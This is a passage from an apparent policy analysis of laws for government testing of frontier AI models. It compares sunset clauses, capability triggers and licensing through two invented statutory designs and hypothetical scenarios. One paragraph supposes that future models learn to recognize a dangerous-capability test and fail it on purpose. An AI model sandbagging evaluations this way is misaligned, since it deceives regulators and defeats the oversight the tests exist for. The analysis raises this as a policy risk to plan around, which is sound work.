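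To prevent this, the trigger and the duty to give access should end on the same day. The official should also be able to rely on other evidence, such as incident reports. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is fairly robust in this respect because the Secretary must apply any published methods for judging a risk before making a finding, but can still make a finding on other facts if the Secretary has published none.

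### Published ideas for laws that adapt

S. 2938, with its temporary testing and compulsory licensing plan, is the closest thing to an adaptive proposal from supporters of licensing.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks a central AI regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that the government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers who chose to take part would be protected from some lawsuits over misuse by customers. Ball argues that even adjustable thresholds have problems, because developers now change models almost weekly and a single "model" is becoming hard to define. He would therefore regulate the company and all its models. He also thinks the rules for the transition to advanced AI may need to be replaced afterwards, with either broader or much lighter ones.

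Ball's proposal can change quickly because it doesn't tie every developer to one set of standards. Its weakness as a testing law is that the most careless developer can stay out of it. Ball does include government testing among the safeguards that a governance system might encourage.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, takes no position on particular bills. It warns that early policy choices can be hard to reverse, and recommends ways to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses. It also recommends collecting reports of harm from models in use and checking whether existing agencies have the authority to respond. Legislators would then fill any gaps in that authority. This approach is more cautious than an automatic trigger, but it depends on somebody being harmed or nearly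 harmed first.

### Two model designs

The two designs below are invented. The first joins a sunset to a report and a guaranteed vote:

> (a) The duty to give government testers access to covered models ends three years after this Act takes effect.
>
> (b) At least nine months before that date, the Comptroller General shall report to Congress on what the tests found and what they cost. The report shall include one bill to renew the duty, along with this section, for three years, and one to replace the duty with licensing.
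>
> (c) Within 90 days of the report, each chamber shall vote on both bills, without amendment. If both become law, the licensing bill prevails.
>
> (d) Testers may finish any test they began before the duty ended.

The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, conducts the review so that the testing agency doesn't review itself. Each chamber votes on both bills because otherwise the House might pass only the licensing bill and the Senate only the renewal bill, and neither would become law.

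In the second design, a capability trigger activates an approval power that ends unless an official makes a fresh finding:

> (a) Within 60 days of each test, the Director shall determine whether the model can disable a regional power grid without human help, and publish the reasons.
>
> (b) If the Director finds that it can, no developer may release a covered model for the next 12 months without the Director's approval. The Director shall approve a model that lacks this capability or whose safeguards meet the standards in section 7.
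>
> (c) The Director may renew this requirement for 12 months at a time on a new finding, based on evidence from the previous six months, that releases without approval would still endanger power grids.
>
> (d) Developers shall give testers access to covered models for as long as this section is in force.

Paragraph (c) ties the licensing requirement to the danger to power grids rather than to the capability because later models will probably keep the capability. If power companies fix the weaknesses, the requirement can end even though the models are as skilled as before. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders use a similar rule for one developer at a time, with 90 days instead of 12 months. Each order must also state the conditions for ending it early, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to end it. Both of these requirements would fit the second design.

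### Both designs in three cases

Suppose either law takes effect on 1 January 2028, and on 1 July 2029 a test shows that Heron can disable a regional grid. Under the first design, Northlight can still release Heron. The report is due by about the start of April 2030 and the votes by the end of June, a year after the test, though Congress could pass an ordinary bill sooner. A year is three doublings at the four-month rate. If both bills fail, testing ends on the last day of 2030 and nothing replaces it, even though the danger is known. Under the second design, the Director has to decide by 30 August 2029 whether Heron has the capability. If she finds that it does, licensing lasts until the end of August 2030 unless she renews it. Northlight could still release Heron while she is deciding, so the drafter might want to add a short hold on the tested model.

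In another scenario, no model has crossed the line by the end of 2034, seven years after the law took effect. Under the first design, Congress has voted twice, in 2030 and 2033. If it renewed the duty both times, the law continues until the end of 2036. Under the second design, developers have never needed approval, but they still have to give testers access, and nothing in particular has prompted Congress to ask whether that is worthwhile. Seven years without a finding could mean that progress has slowed or that the test is too hard. If task length had doubled 21 times, it would be much more likely that the test is too hard. The second design therefore needs a regular outside check of the test.

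The power-grid test could also stop working. Suppose that after the 2029 finding, new models learn to recognize the test and fail it on purpose. The first design still produces a vote, but Congress will learn little from the report except that the test results are unreliable, and each side will probably read that as support for its own view. The second design does worse, because without good evidence for a renewal, the licensing requirement ends in August 2030 even if the grids are no safer. If models had learned to do this before the Director made any finding, the requirement might never have begun.

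Treating a broken test as proof of danger would solve this for supporters of licensing, but opponents would face a requirement that might never end. As a compromise, the law could let the Director certify that no reliable test exists. The certificate would extend an existing licensing requirement once, by six months, and start the first design's report and votes. If no requirement existed yet, it would start only the report and votes.

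### Does automatic escalation decide too early?

The best argument against the second design is that Congress would commit to licensing before it has the evidence. It would have to write the standards in section 7 by the end of 2027, and by July 2029 models might handle tasks more than 20 times as long. The members who vote for the law also won't have to explain a delayed product in 2029. Ball thinks nobody can predict whether later rules should be stricter or lighter, which supports this objection because the trigger can only make them stricter.

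Supporters can reply that licensing doesn't begin until there is evidence of the capability. Congress decides in advance only what happens once that evidence exists, and it can repeal the clause. Having no trigger is also a commitment, since Northlight could release Heron while Congress debated. This reply addresses the danger well but the remedy less well, because a test showing that Heron can disable a grid doesn't show that the standards in section 7 are any good. Letting the Director update the standards would help, as would adding a second trigger that reduces duties when the danger falls.

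The disagreement then depends largely on which mistake is worse. Someone who worries that a developer will publish a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can take back, may accept a year of unnecessary licensing. But the 12-month limit will do little to reassure someone who expects the Director to renew the requirement every year regardless of the evidence. A cap of two renewals, after which only Congress could extend the requirement, would partly address that concern.

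### Does an expiry date give opponents a free exit?

Supporters of licensing have a similar complaint about the first design, that opponents of any testing law can vote against both bills and wait for the duty to end. Those opponents need a majority in only one chamber, or the president and 34 senators to sustain a veto. The House could also suspend the guaranteed votes, as it has done with other fast-track procedures.

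Developers have less reason to want the duty to give access to expire if preemption ends on the same day. They would then be free of federal testing, but states could write their own rules. The sponsors of the June draft already put an end date on preemption, which is half of this idea. The threat of state rules works only if states are likely to act, and it is more credible now that California and New York have frontier-model laws.

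The law could also extend the testing duty by a year if either chamber fails to vote. Leaders who opposed testing would then have a reason to hold the votes, and the law couldn't lapse just because Congress ran out of time. A developer might challenge this clause under *INS v. Chadha*, arguing that it lets a single chamber prolong a legal duty by refusing to vote. A majority could still openly vote to end testing, and people who don't want a testing law to become permanent would say that an expiry date is meant to allow this.
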